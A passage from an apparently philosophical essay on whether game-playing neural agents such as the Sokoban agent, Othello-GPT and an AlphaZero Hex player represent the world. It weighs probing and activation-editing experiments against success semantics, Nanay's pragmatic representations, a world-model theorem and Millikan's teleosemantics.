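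| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, but very unevenly. For the agent's path in layer 3, they succeeded on 28% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded on well over half the levels. This is probably because the edit is applied to the short path at every step, and almost any large enough disturbance can put the agent off it. So the 98.8% is not all due to what the trained direction stands for. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded on 80.6% of levels and the random ones on 4.1%.

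Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and gave each copy five extra steps to compute before it had to move. The probes decoded best from the copies that gained the most solved levels from the extra time. This fits with the agent using the decoded states, but it is weaker evidence than the edits, because any two measures that improve with training will tend to rise together.

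In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same kind of network more stringently. They used ordinary levels from the hard set of a standard collection, edited the activations at one square at a time, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match the edit. They also probed for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next. The "average" column covers every alternative they tried, while the "best case" column counts a position as a success if any alternative worked.

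| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Edit works, average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box decoded slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits made with it had almost no effect on play. A good F1 score is therefore a poor predictor of how much an edit will change play.

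Only the box directions had a strong effect, and even there about half of the edits failed. Where any edit worked, an average of about 1.8 of the three alternative directions worked. Edits tended to fail when they called for a push that would leave the box stuck, for example against a wall it would have to come away from later. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that their method contributed to the failures. They changed the activations only at the box's current square, so the activations for the other squares still held information that contradicted the new direction.

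The figure for the agent's own direction is harder to reconcile with the earlier result. Bush and colleagues could send the agent down the long path in more than 90% of levels at every layer, while here the best case is 20.7%. Part of the difference may come from editing a whole path instead of one square, and another part probably comes from the levels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the states for the agent's direction matter only when it isn't pushing a box. In the hand-made levels, the agent was walking to the boxes when the edit took effect. In ordinary play, it spends much of its time pushing, and then the box's direction determines the move. So whether the agent uses the state for its own direction seems to depend on whether it is pushing a box.

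### Channels that need no probe

The 2025 paper analyzed the network from the 2024 study and found a simpler way to read it. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and could label most of them. For example, one channel is high at a square when the agent will push a box from that square to the right. Twenty channels follow the paths of boxes, ten follow the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, 16 hold the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear pattern.

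Researchers can read a path channel without training a classifier, so no probe could have worked out the answer itself. People labelled the channels by looking at their activations, which has its own risks, but a simple automatic labelling method gave similar results on four more networks trained from different random starting points.

To test whether the network depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the previous observation, so that it still took a fairly normal value. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in number, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels. This cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only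 part of the gap.

They then edited the channels on 10,000 steps of play and counted a success when the agent took the intended alternative action. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own direction, editing the channels raised the success rate from the probe's 20.7% to 53.2%. Some of the earlier failures must therefore have been due to the probe or the way it was used, and this could also explain failures for the next box and the next target.

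The highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from edits to channels that hold the next move just before the network outputs it. Such strong control is expected so close to the output. Editing the output itself would succeed every time, and nobody would conclude that the output represents the board. A high success rate shows that a state affects the agent's actions, and the states closest to the output will usually score best whether or not they represent anything in the game.

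### Othello-GPT, a network trained without reward

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next move in games of Othello, not to win them. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The training data were lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or the board. These lists don't directly show who owns a square now, because later moves can flip a disc several times.

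Their network, Othello-GPT, predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. It still scored 99.98% when the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data and tested it on the full range, so it had not simply memorised games.

Probes recovered the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7%, but only if the probes were nonlinear. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore raise the possibility that the activations hold only the list of moves, and that a powerful probe learned the rules of Othello in its own training and computed the board from those moves.

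In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) removed much of this doubt. Using the same trained weights, they found that a linear probe could tell whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for colour had probably failed because a disc is black if it is mine and I am Black, or if it is yours and I am White. This is like testing whether two units are equal, which no weighted sum of the two can do. A linear probe is also too simple to play through a game of Othello, so the network must have computed the board state itself.

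They then added a vector to the activations at every layer to turn a square from "yours" into "mine", or the reverse. The network's predictions changed to moves that fitted the edited board. This is a more exact result than a change in direction, since the rules of Othello fix which moves become legal when a particular disc changes owner. Late in the game, the network often computed its next move before it had computed the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network probably doesn't need the board. As with the Sokoban agent's own direction, a state can guide the output in one part of the game and have no effect in another.

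Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the task, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which matches a model's internal states to the board without labelled examples, and they found that the models had learned very similar board features. They call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. The result makes it much less likely that the first finding was a quirk of one network, but accuracy of this kind measures the information in a model's internal states, so the evidence that a model uses that information still comes from experiments that edit those states.

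The version of Othello-GPT that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained without reward, on moves picked at random from the legal ones, so its training data held no information about good play. Yet edits worked on it much as they did on the Sokoban agent, so a successful edit can't be evidence that reward gave a state its content. An account that relies on training could instead appeal to Othello-GPT's training target, which was the next move.

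### When a used state counts as a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposed three criteria for language models that carry over to game agents with little change. For a pattern of activations to represent a property in some task, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the same criteria for research that explains networks by their internal workings.

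The box directions in the Sokoban agent do well on the first two criteria. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board, and the edits changed the pushes in the predicted way. The criterion of misrepresentation is harder to test. Othello-GPT seems a good candidate after an edit, since the network then registers a square as "mine" when the moves have made it "yours", and predicts moves for a board that doesn't exist. But calling the state false assumes that it is about the board the moves produced. Someone could reply that it is about whatever causes these activations, including a researcher's edit, and is therefore still true. This is the disjunction problem again, and the experiment can't settle it.

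Yetman thinks the third criterion, misrepresentation, should go. He says Harding adopted it because representations should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentations why it fails. Yetman replies that a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by sticking to them. Accuracy explains success or failure only together with how the system uses the state, so he sees no need to test for misrepresentation. His own criteria are that the state carries information the system can exploit, and that its causal role in behaviour holds up under small changes in conditions.

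These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but not that something could represent without being able to misrepresent. They rely on representations that can misrepresent, such as a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. Harding's criterion requires only that possibility, so it still stands, even if the reason for it needs repair. Yetman also points out that knowledge is representational although nobody can know something false. But the belief that makes up a piece of knowledge could have been false if the world had been different, and that is enough to meet Harding's criterion.

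Yetman has the stronger position in practice, because none of the probing or editing experiments on game agents tests directly for misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also omit this criterion, which they consider redundant for their purposes. They ask whether a language model has an internal state that tracks whether statements are true, and presumably such a state has a standard by which it can be wrong. A probe for box directions has no such standard, because the researcher chose the labels and the network might be tracking something else that correlates with them.

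Baker and colleagues separate four things that people may mean when they call a state a representation, instead of choosing a single definition. The state may carry information, the information may be useful for some task, its format may be one that later parts of the system can use, and those parts may actually use it. They then distinguish three levels. Level 1 requires only information, Level 2 requires that the information be useful or in a usable format, and Level 3 requires actual use. In one example, a person watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many states in the person's nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or small clusters, and all of them could be useful, so they count at Level 2. Only the states that contribute to the judgement count at Level 3.

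The scheme can resolve some disagreements about game agents. The Sokoban agent represents the next box at Level 2, since a linear probe recovers it and it matters for the game, but there is little evidence so far that the agent represents it at Level 3. Two researchers with different levels in mind could therefore give opposite answers about whether the agent represents the next box without disagreeing about any experiment. Baker and colleagues insist that the levels serve different purposes and that Level 3 is not simply the best one.

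In the two-door agent, *h* meets the Level 3 standard and *g* does not. Whether *g* counts at Level 2 depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to pick a door, the wall's colour is useless, because it never changes which door is best. If the agent also had to bet on its choice, *g* would be useful without any change to what it stores. Level 3 doesn't depend on the task description, but it excludes stored information that could become useful later. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound. The stored sounds don't yet help the person understand the phrase, but they will once the person learns the language, and they don't count at Level 3 until then. Likewise, if someone removed the lamp and trained the agent further, it could learn to choose by *g*, which had stored the wall's colour all along.

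### What edits cannot show

An edit can put a network into a state that it never enters in play. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had to search for a workable edit strength, because strong edits could make the agent act at random and weak ones could fail to change its move. Even a moderate edit may produce a combination that doesn't occur in normal play, such as a new direction at one square and the old route at all the others. In Othello-GPT, the edited board contradicts the list of moves, which the network still receives as input. An edit may therefore fail because it damaged the network, even if the agent uses the probed state. A successful edit could work through a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary play.

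The two-door agent avoids this problem because its units are so simple. Flipping *h* changes whether the stored lamp and wall agree, and the agent meets both cases in normal play, since lamp and wall disagree in 23% of episodes. If another unit always stored a copy of *h*, flipping *h* alone would create a mismatch that never occurred in training, and a researcher could not use the agent's record to predict what it would do. Smaller edits help, and so does letting the network recompute an erased value, as in the 2025 Sokoban study, but neither guarantees a normal state.

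The copy also makes an edit that has no effect hard to interpret. If the policy went through the right door whenever either unit stored "right", flipping only one of them would change nothing, although both play a part in the choice. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. If instead the policy ignored the copy, a probe that read only the copy would score perfectly, but an edit based on it would do nothing. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the lamp's side. Because the agent runs on a computer, researchers can rerun the same episode and edit the two units separately and together, but this is much harder when they don't know where the copies are.

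A single pattern of activations can also carry information about several features that affect behaviour, so that an edit for one changes the others too. Harding suggests checking that, after an edit meant to change one property, probes for other properties still give roughly the same predictions. The random probes in the Sokoban study don't check this, because they test whether any disturbance of that size would work, not whether the trained direction changed something besides the box's route. However, Harding's check can wrongly count against a precise edit. If two features almost always occur together in the game, a probe for one may be reading the other, and its predictions will then change even if the edit changed only what it was meant to.

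An edit that passes all these tests shows that later parts of the network act on the state, which makes them something like what Millikan calls a consumer. It doesn't settle the content of the state. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the frog, whose brain has an area that responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap of the tongue. Researchers have known for decades that this area controls how frogs catch prey, but they still argue about whether its states mean "frog food" or "small moving object". Frogs reportedly go for pieces of cardboard that are shaped and move like a worm. This suggests which features trigger the snap, but not whether a frog that snaps at cardboard has made a mistake.

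The same goes for *h*. Flipping it sends the agent to the other door but moves neither the lamp nor the apple. If *h* is about the lamp, the flip makes it false, and the agent goes to the wrong door as a result. If *h* is about the apple, the flip usually makes it false, but makes it true in the 5% of episodes where the lamp was misleading. If *h* is an instruction to go left or right, the flip changes the instruction and makes nothing false. All three readings predict a return of 0.05. To choose between them, we need some idea of what the agent's choice of door is supposed to achieve.

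## Success semantics and tests of when behaviour succeeds

According to success semantics, a state is about whatever has to be true for the actions it causes to succeed. When unit *h* stores "left", the two-door agent goes left, and it gets the apple if and only if the apple is on the left. So *h* is about the apple. The lamp put the unit into that state, but which side the lamp was on makes no difference to whether going left succeeds.

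### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

In his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey says that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, meaning only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful only if they are poisonous, so he suggests that any actions "for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful.

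Ramsey claimed very little for this account. He thought an exact analysis would be very difficult, and in the next paragraph he turned to beliefs that people put into words, which he considered the proper subject for logic. Taken literally, the passage also makes the chicken's belief part of its behaviour, so there would be no belief inside the chicken for a probe to find.

Under J. T. Whyte's 1990 principle, which Nanay quotes, a belief is true if it guarantees the fulfilment of "any desire" that combines with it to cause an action. The principle covers every belief, including those Ramsey set aside. It also treats beliefs as causes of action, so a pattern of activations could in principle be a belief.

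The word "any" matters because different desires test different parts of a belief. Someone who believes that the only exit is on the left will go left if they want to leave, which succeeds if there is an exit on the left. If they want to avoid the exit, they will go right, which succeeds if there is no exit on the right. The two-door agent only looks for the apple, so its behaviour provides only one such test.

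### Holding the state fixed and changing the world

To find out whether an agent uses a state, researchers edit the state and watch for a change in behaviour. Finding the state's success condition takes nearly the reverse experiment. The researcher holds the state fixed, changes the world, and records whether the resulting behaviour earns reward. Write R(s, w) for the return when an agent in state s acts in world w. In a game that pays either 1 or 0, the success condition of s is the set of worlds

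$$C(s) = \{\, w : R(s,w) = 1 \,\}$$

With *h* held at "left", the two-door agent always goes left, and the results are as follows.

| Apple | Lamp | Return |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1 |
| left | right | 1 |
| right | left | 0 |
| right | right | 0 |

The return depends on the apple, not the lamp. Ordinary play produces only the rows with the lamp on the left, because *h* copies the lamp. The researcher therefore has to set the unit by hand to learn that the lamp makes no difference.

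In the same experiment on *g*, the agent picks the same door whichever colour *g* stores, so it succeeds in the same worlds. The unit therefore has no success condition of its own, although it carries 0.28 bits of information about the apple. Success semantics has an advantage here over the informational accounts, which gave both units content. It also allows *h* to be false, as it is in the 5% of episodes where the lamp is over the wrong door.

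The experiment is harder to run on a real game. The two-door agent can't see the apple, so a researcher can move the apple without disturbing the agent's state. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, and moving a box soon changes its activations. The researcher would have to reset the state at every step, and a network that keeps receiving contrary evidence may stop behaving normally. It is also unclear when to score the outcome, because whether an early push succeeds depends on the pushes that follow it. The Sokoban researchers edited the state and left the board unchanged, so their results don't provide the entries for a table like this one.

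### Locked cupboards and jammed doors

Whyte's principle requires a guarantee of success, which hardly any single belief provides. My belief that the cookies are in the cupboard won't get me the cookies if I am wrong about where the cupboard is. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, objects that even someone who gets a fact right may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that misdirects the action.

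The standard reply compares several actions. A belief B₁ helps cause one action along with beliefs B₂ and B₃, and another along with B₄ and B₅. The content of B₁ is then whatever guarantees that the first action succeeds if B₂ and B₃ are true, and that the second succeeds if B₄ and B₅ are true. The contents of all the beliefs are determined together, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations.

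However, the agent's successes and failures can settle what each unit represents only if its actions depend on the units in enough different ways. Suppose that someone spins the two-door agent around in half of all episodes, and that a unit *r* records whether this happened. The agent takes the door on its left if *h* stores "left" and *r* stores "not spun", or if *h* stores "right" and *r* stores "spun". When both units are wrong, the agent still finds the apple. Reversing the reading of both units, so that "left" means right and "spun" means not spun, would therefore fit every success and failure equally well. Only an action that depended on one of the units alone could rule out the reversed reading. Such actions may be rare in a large network, where every move depends on thousands of activations.

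Even if all of an agent's beliefs are true, something it has no belief about can make its action fail. I may be right that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard, but the cupboard may be locked. Blackburn raises this problem, and so does Robert Brandom in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994). Whyte's answer was that people also act on a "no-impediment belief", a belief that nothing physical stands in the way. That belief is false when the cupboard is locked, so the failure does come from a false belief.

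Nanay argues that this answer fails whichever way we define the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to be motivated, there is little reason to think it exists. I wouldn't go to a cupboard I believed was locked, but not believing that it is locked is different from believing that it is open. People also often try things they think might not work. If we instead define the no-impediment belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the others were true, the principle is true by definition and gives no information about what the other beliefs mean. Brandom made much the same complaint, that Whyte saves the principle "only by trivializing it".

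Suppose both doors in the two-door agent's game share a latch that jams in 1% of episodes, independently of everything else. The average return falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. Nothing about *h* has changed, and *h* carries no information about the latch. But going left now succeeds only if the apple is on the left and the latch is free. If the content of *h* includes this whole condition, *h* is false in every episode with a jam, including the 0.95% of all episodes in which *h* represents the apple's location correctly. The content would also have to include that the floor holds, that nobody moves the apple, and so on without end. A no-impediment belief can't solve this problem, because the agent has no unit that could store one.

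### States that guide action directly

Nanay restricts Whyte's theory to what Nanay calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately lead to an action and guide it. He also drops Whyte's guarantee of success, so a correct representation only has to make success more probable. For example, to pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. Getting these right makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the apple might explode.

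He argues that such states aren't beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. They miss at first and then adapt. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Throughout this readjustment they see the basket in front of them and believe that it is there, so some other state that guides the throw must be changing.

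Nanay requires the increase in probability to hold regardless of what else is in the agent's mind, to avoid Blackburn's objection. A correct representation of where the apple is helps a person grasp it whatever else they believe, whereas a true belief about the cookies helps only if the person's other beliefs are suitable. In the two-door agent, *h* meets this condition because it raises the probability of success whatever the value of *g*. The box directions in the Sokoban network probably don't, because edits to one square often failed while the rest of the plan pointed elsewhere.

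The jammed latch is still a problem for Nanay's account. Setting aside a clause about actions that are parts of other actions, he defines a representation's correctness condition as whatever raises the probability of success for the action it guides. With *h* at "left", the apple's being on the left raises that probability from 0 to 0.99, and the latch's being free raises it from 0 to 0.95. So his definition doesn't require the latch to be part of the content, but it doesn't exclude it either. He could reply that the latch isn't among the features the agent represents, but this assumes what the account is supposed to explain.

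One repair is to compare a state's success condition with those of its alternatives. If *h* stores "right", the agent succeeds when the apple is on the right and the latch is free. The condition for "left" also includes the free latch and differs only in the apple's side, so we could treat whatever the conditions share as background. This fails if each door has its own latch, since the left latch matters only for going left. It works better to also require that *h* carry information about its content. *h* carries information about the lamp and the apple but not about either latch, while success depends on the apple and the latches but not the lamp. Only the apple's side meets both requirements. This gives the intuitive answer, but success no longer determines the content by itself.

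Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, note that a false perception can be useful by accident, which they think Nanay overlooks. Suppose a fault makes *h* store "right" when the lamp is on the left, in an episode where the lamp is misleading. The agent goes right and finds the apple. If *h* is about the lamp, it was false and the agent was lucky, but on success semantics it was true. Someone who finds this implausible has a reason to prefer the lamp reading, or at least to want evidence from more than one action.

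Foxall and Pinheiro also doubt that psychologists could discover what a pragmatic representation is about without asking people what they believe. They argue that researchers would otherwise only be inferring the representation from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers can't ask a Sokoban agent, but they can locate a state in its activations and set it to a value of their choice before they know anything about when it leads to success. So this objection is weaker for networks than for people. It is less clear whether a network has the kind of state that Nanay describes. Foxall and Pinheiro mention a robot that grasps a cup, and they don't choose between three options: the robot doesn't act, it has something like mental representations, or actions don't need them.

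### The circle between belief and desire

Whyte's account explains the content of beliefs through the desires they help to fulfil, so desires need contents too. The natural definition of desire mirrors the one for belief: a desire for cherries is a state that leads the agent to do what would get it cherries if its beliefs were true. But then each definition depends on the other. For example, the two-door agent's behaviour makes sense if it wants the apple and *h* = "left" means that the apple is on the left, but it makes just as much sense if the agent wants to avoid the apple and *h* = "left" means that the apple is on the right.

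In "The normal rewards of success" (1991), Whyte tried to break the circle by starting with basic desires whose contents don't depend on belief. He proposed that a basic desire is for the outcome that makes the desire go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led to it. A punch in the stomach might also end my desire for cherries, but it wouldn't make me more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to the punch.

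Some cases don't fit this proposal. If someone slips cherries into my handbag without my noticing, my desire to have cherries is fulfilled, but the desire doesn't go away and nothing is reinforced. Convincing imitation cherries would remove the desire and reinforce my behaviour, even if I wanted real ones. Whyte therefore added that the outcome must still have these effects however much the agent's perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that what counts as an improvement depends on what the agent wants, which makes the account circular again. Some defenders of Whyte begin with simpler desires, such as a craving for a cherry-like taste, which imitation cherries satisfy completely.

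Training reward literally reinforces a game agent's behaviour, but whether it can stand in for a desire depends on what training does to a state. The experiment in the table doesn't depend on the answer, because the researcher decides to count reward as success. The resulting contents are therefore relative to that decision.

### Using a concept to win at Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues compared what probes could read from a game-playing agent with when the agent's behaviour succeeded. The agent was a version of AlphaZero trained to play Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two edges with a chain wins.

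The researchers picked nine concepts that people teach to beginners. One is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one, the player can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Seven of the nine are useful patterns like this. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are places where a player shouldn't waste a move.

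For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and fitted a linear probe to every layer. The boards without it had the same number of pieces, but scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information in a board but made it meaningless as a Hex position. The score was the probe's accuracy minus the control's, and it was high for most of the useful patterns. Two useful patterns that occur along the edges of the board scored low, apparently because they were easy to detect even on the rearranged boards.

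They then built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would win if it used the concept correctly and lose if it didn't. In the bridge test, the opponent has nearly completed a chain and plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent has to answer in the other. The boards had to leave the agent no other way to win because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one. In one position from its own games, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. If it ignores a bridge when it has other ways to win, we can't tell from that whether it recognises the bridge.

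By the end of training, the agent could use all seven useful patterns to win. It did worse on dead and captured cells, still playing pointless moves in 25% of the tests, and the probes also scored lower for these concepts than for most of the others. On success semantics, the reason may be that filling a dead cell in a position that is already won doesn't change the result, so the agent succeeds whether or not it recognises the cell as dead. In that case, a state that registered dead cells would be in the same position as *g*.

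The agent's results on these tests started to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that AlphaZero's search found the right moves first, and that the network picked up the concepts later, when it learned to imitate the search. So for part of training the whole agent won positions that require a bridge, while probes found little trace of bridges in its network. If we go by success alone, we might give the agent a state about bridges that no part of the network has yet, because the success of the whole agent doesn't show which of its parts has the content.

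The tests also don't show which condition the agent responds to, because in every one the opponent was about to complete a winning chain. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the concepts could amount to "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". They reply that the agent's scores differed between concepts, though not by much, and that it would have had to use the concept to interrupt the chain anyway. The second reply is weak if the aim is to identify content, because a state for "the opponent is about to win here" would pass the same tests. Boards on which a bridge matters but the opponent isn't close to winning would separate the two readings, but on those boards the agent could usually win some other way, so its result wouldn't show whether it had used the bridge.

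They also say they didn't run a counterfactual study, so they can't show that failing to recognise a concept on some board causes an agent to fail to use it there. They changed the board and let the agent's state change with it, while the experiment in the table would hold the state fixed. Later edits to other game agents partly fill this gap by showing that a decoded state can drive play, but those agents don't play Hex.

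One result fits Nanay's restriction fairly well. Probes detect a concept best in the final layers, close to the choice of move, when using it would win the game at once, and best in the middle layers when it would help only in the long run. If success conditions give content only to states that guide action directly, they are probably more informative about the final layers than about the middle ones.

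### Recovering a model of the world from success at many goals

Lovering and colleagues tested concepts that people had chosen in advance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at enough different goals. They prove that such an agent's policy determines a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

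They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state completely, receives a goal, and always makes the same move for the same goal and history. A goal can require it to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such requirements, whose length is the goal's depth n, or alternatives, such as repairing a machine *or* finding an engineer. Finally, they assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered estimate then satisfies

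$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals up to depth 51, and at most 0.01 with goals up to depth 5,001. For an agent with only half the best possible chance of success, the error is still at most 0.14 at depth 51. So even if an agent fails quite often, the environment's transition probabilities can be estimated accurately from its policy, provided that its goals are long enough.

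The proof recovers the model by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose we want to know how often an action leads to a certain outcome. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can open with one move, then take the action ten times and get the outcome at most r times, or it can open with a different move, then take the action ten times and get the outcome more than r times. Its opening move shows which bet it prefers. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six is about 35% and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" until r reaches 7 and then switches, which gives an estimate of seven out of ten, or 0.7.

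This resembles the simultaneous equations that defenders of Whyte use, with a range of goals in place of a range of beliefs. Richens and colleagues also show that some of the goals must take more than one step to achieve. If an agent only pursues goals that it has to achieve with its next step, no method can recover anything about the probabilities, because a perfect agent only needs to know which action is best. For the two-door agent, following the lamp is the best policy whether the lamp is right in 95% of episodes or in 81%, as long as it beats the wall, so nobody could work out the 95% figure from the policy.

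Even an agent with longer goals can fail to track rare events. If the chance of a jammed latch is P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice that probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without its policy reflecting the jams at all. This partly eases the worry that content swells to include too much, since competence doesn't require an agent to keep track of every condition on which its success depends.

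Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the bound. The environment was tiny, so this result doesn't show that the method would be practical for a game like Hex.

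They say clearly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and don't claim that the agent uses it, for example to plan, or knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. They add that the activations must encode the model too, because the policy is a function of them. This is true of the activations across all goals. On any single run, the activations only have to determine the next move, so the agent need not have a state that stands for "0.7", and a probe could find nothing. The researcher may be the first to compute that number, by running through the bets and noting where the agent switches.

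Richens and colleagues also criticise the alternative, in which researchers edit a state and see behaviour change as if the world had changed. They think that using this to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because assuming consistent behaviour under edits is nearly assuming that the agent already has a causal model. This would be a serious problem if researchers assumed the consistency, but in the Sokoban and Othello experiments they observed it, and the edits could have failed, as many did.

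*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose moves at random and to environments that they see only in part. It shows that a randomising agent still needs a model, even though randomised methods can sometimes solve a problem with less understanding than a fixed procedure needs. The estimates are worse for such agents, and the proof requires δ to be below one half. The proof also uses fewer goals, since two alternatives at a time are enough.

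Neither theorem leaves much room for misrepresentation. Both assume that the agent's chance of success in the real environment is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. With deep enough goals, the recovered model therefore has to be close to the truth, and the bound doesn't show whether any remaining error is the agent's mistake or a limit of the method. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would allow for false models. It assumes that the agent reaches the required fraction *according to its own model*, and the same method then recovers that model, mistakes included. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

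## Teleosemantics and the record of training

Under success semantics, a researcher had to decide that the two-door agent succeeds when it finds the apple. Teleosemantics takes the standard of success from the agent's past. In David Papineau's version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is for whatever effect explains why selection favoured it, and a belief is true in the conditions where acting on it would satisfy that desire. This avoids defining belief and desire in terms of each other, because the desire's content doesn't depend on any belief. If the agent chooses doors as it does because that got it apples in training, then finding the apple is a success regardless of what a researcher decides to score.

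### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Ruth Millikan developed the most detailed account of how a history gives something a purpose, in a 1984 book and in "Biosemantics" (1989). *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) roughly defines what she calls a proper function. An item can have F as its proper function because it is a copy, or some other reproduction, of earlier items that did F, and exists because they did F. It can also have F as a "derived" proper function, if it is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function and normally achieves F by making such items.

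Derived functions matter for networks because training keeps the weights, while a probe reads temporary values, such as today's "left" in *h*. That "left" gets its function from the weights that produce it. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with the octopus. Selection favoured the mechanisms that produce camouflage patterns on its surface, and a pattern that no octopus has shown before still has the function of hiding this octopus where it is. We can assume for now that weights adjusted in many small steps count as "reproductions" of earlier weights, though this isn't obvious.

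On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped beavers survive when there really was danger, so danger is what Millikan calls a Normal condition for the divers to do their job, and the splash means danger. She capitalizes the word because whether a condition is Normal doesn't depend on how often it holds. Most sperm never reach an egg, but an egg was present every time a sperm performed its function. Similarly, a splash would still mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms.

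A state can therefore be about something that it tracks badly. If the lamp were right in only 55% of episodes and nothing else in the room gave any clue, *h* would carry 0.007 bits of information about the apple. It would still be about the apple, so long as the matches explained why the agent kept choosing by *h*.

### The mechanism that picks the door

In the two-door agent, the producer is an encoder that sets *h* and *g* when the agent sees the room. The consumer is a picker that turns the value of *h* into a choice of door at the end of the corridor. To find the picker's Normal condition, we need the record of the episodes in which it earned reward. Over 1,000 episodes late in training, the record would on average look like this.

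| | 950 rewarded episodes | 50 unrewarded episodes |
|---|---|---|
| *h* matched the apple's side | 950 | 0 |
| *h* matched the lamp's side | 950 | 50 |
| *g* matched the wall's colour | 950 | 50 |
| *g* matched the apple's side | 760 | 40 |

The picker earned reward exactly when *h* matched the apple's side. In the 50 failures, *h* matched the lamp just as well as before, so matching the lamp wasn't enough to earn reward. On Millikan's theory, *h* = "left" therefore means that the apple is on the left, and it is false whenever the lamp misleads the agent.

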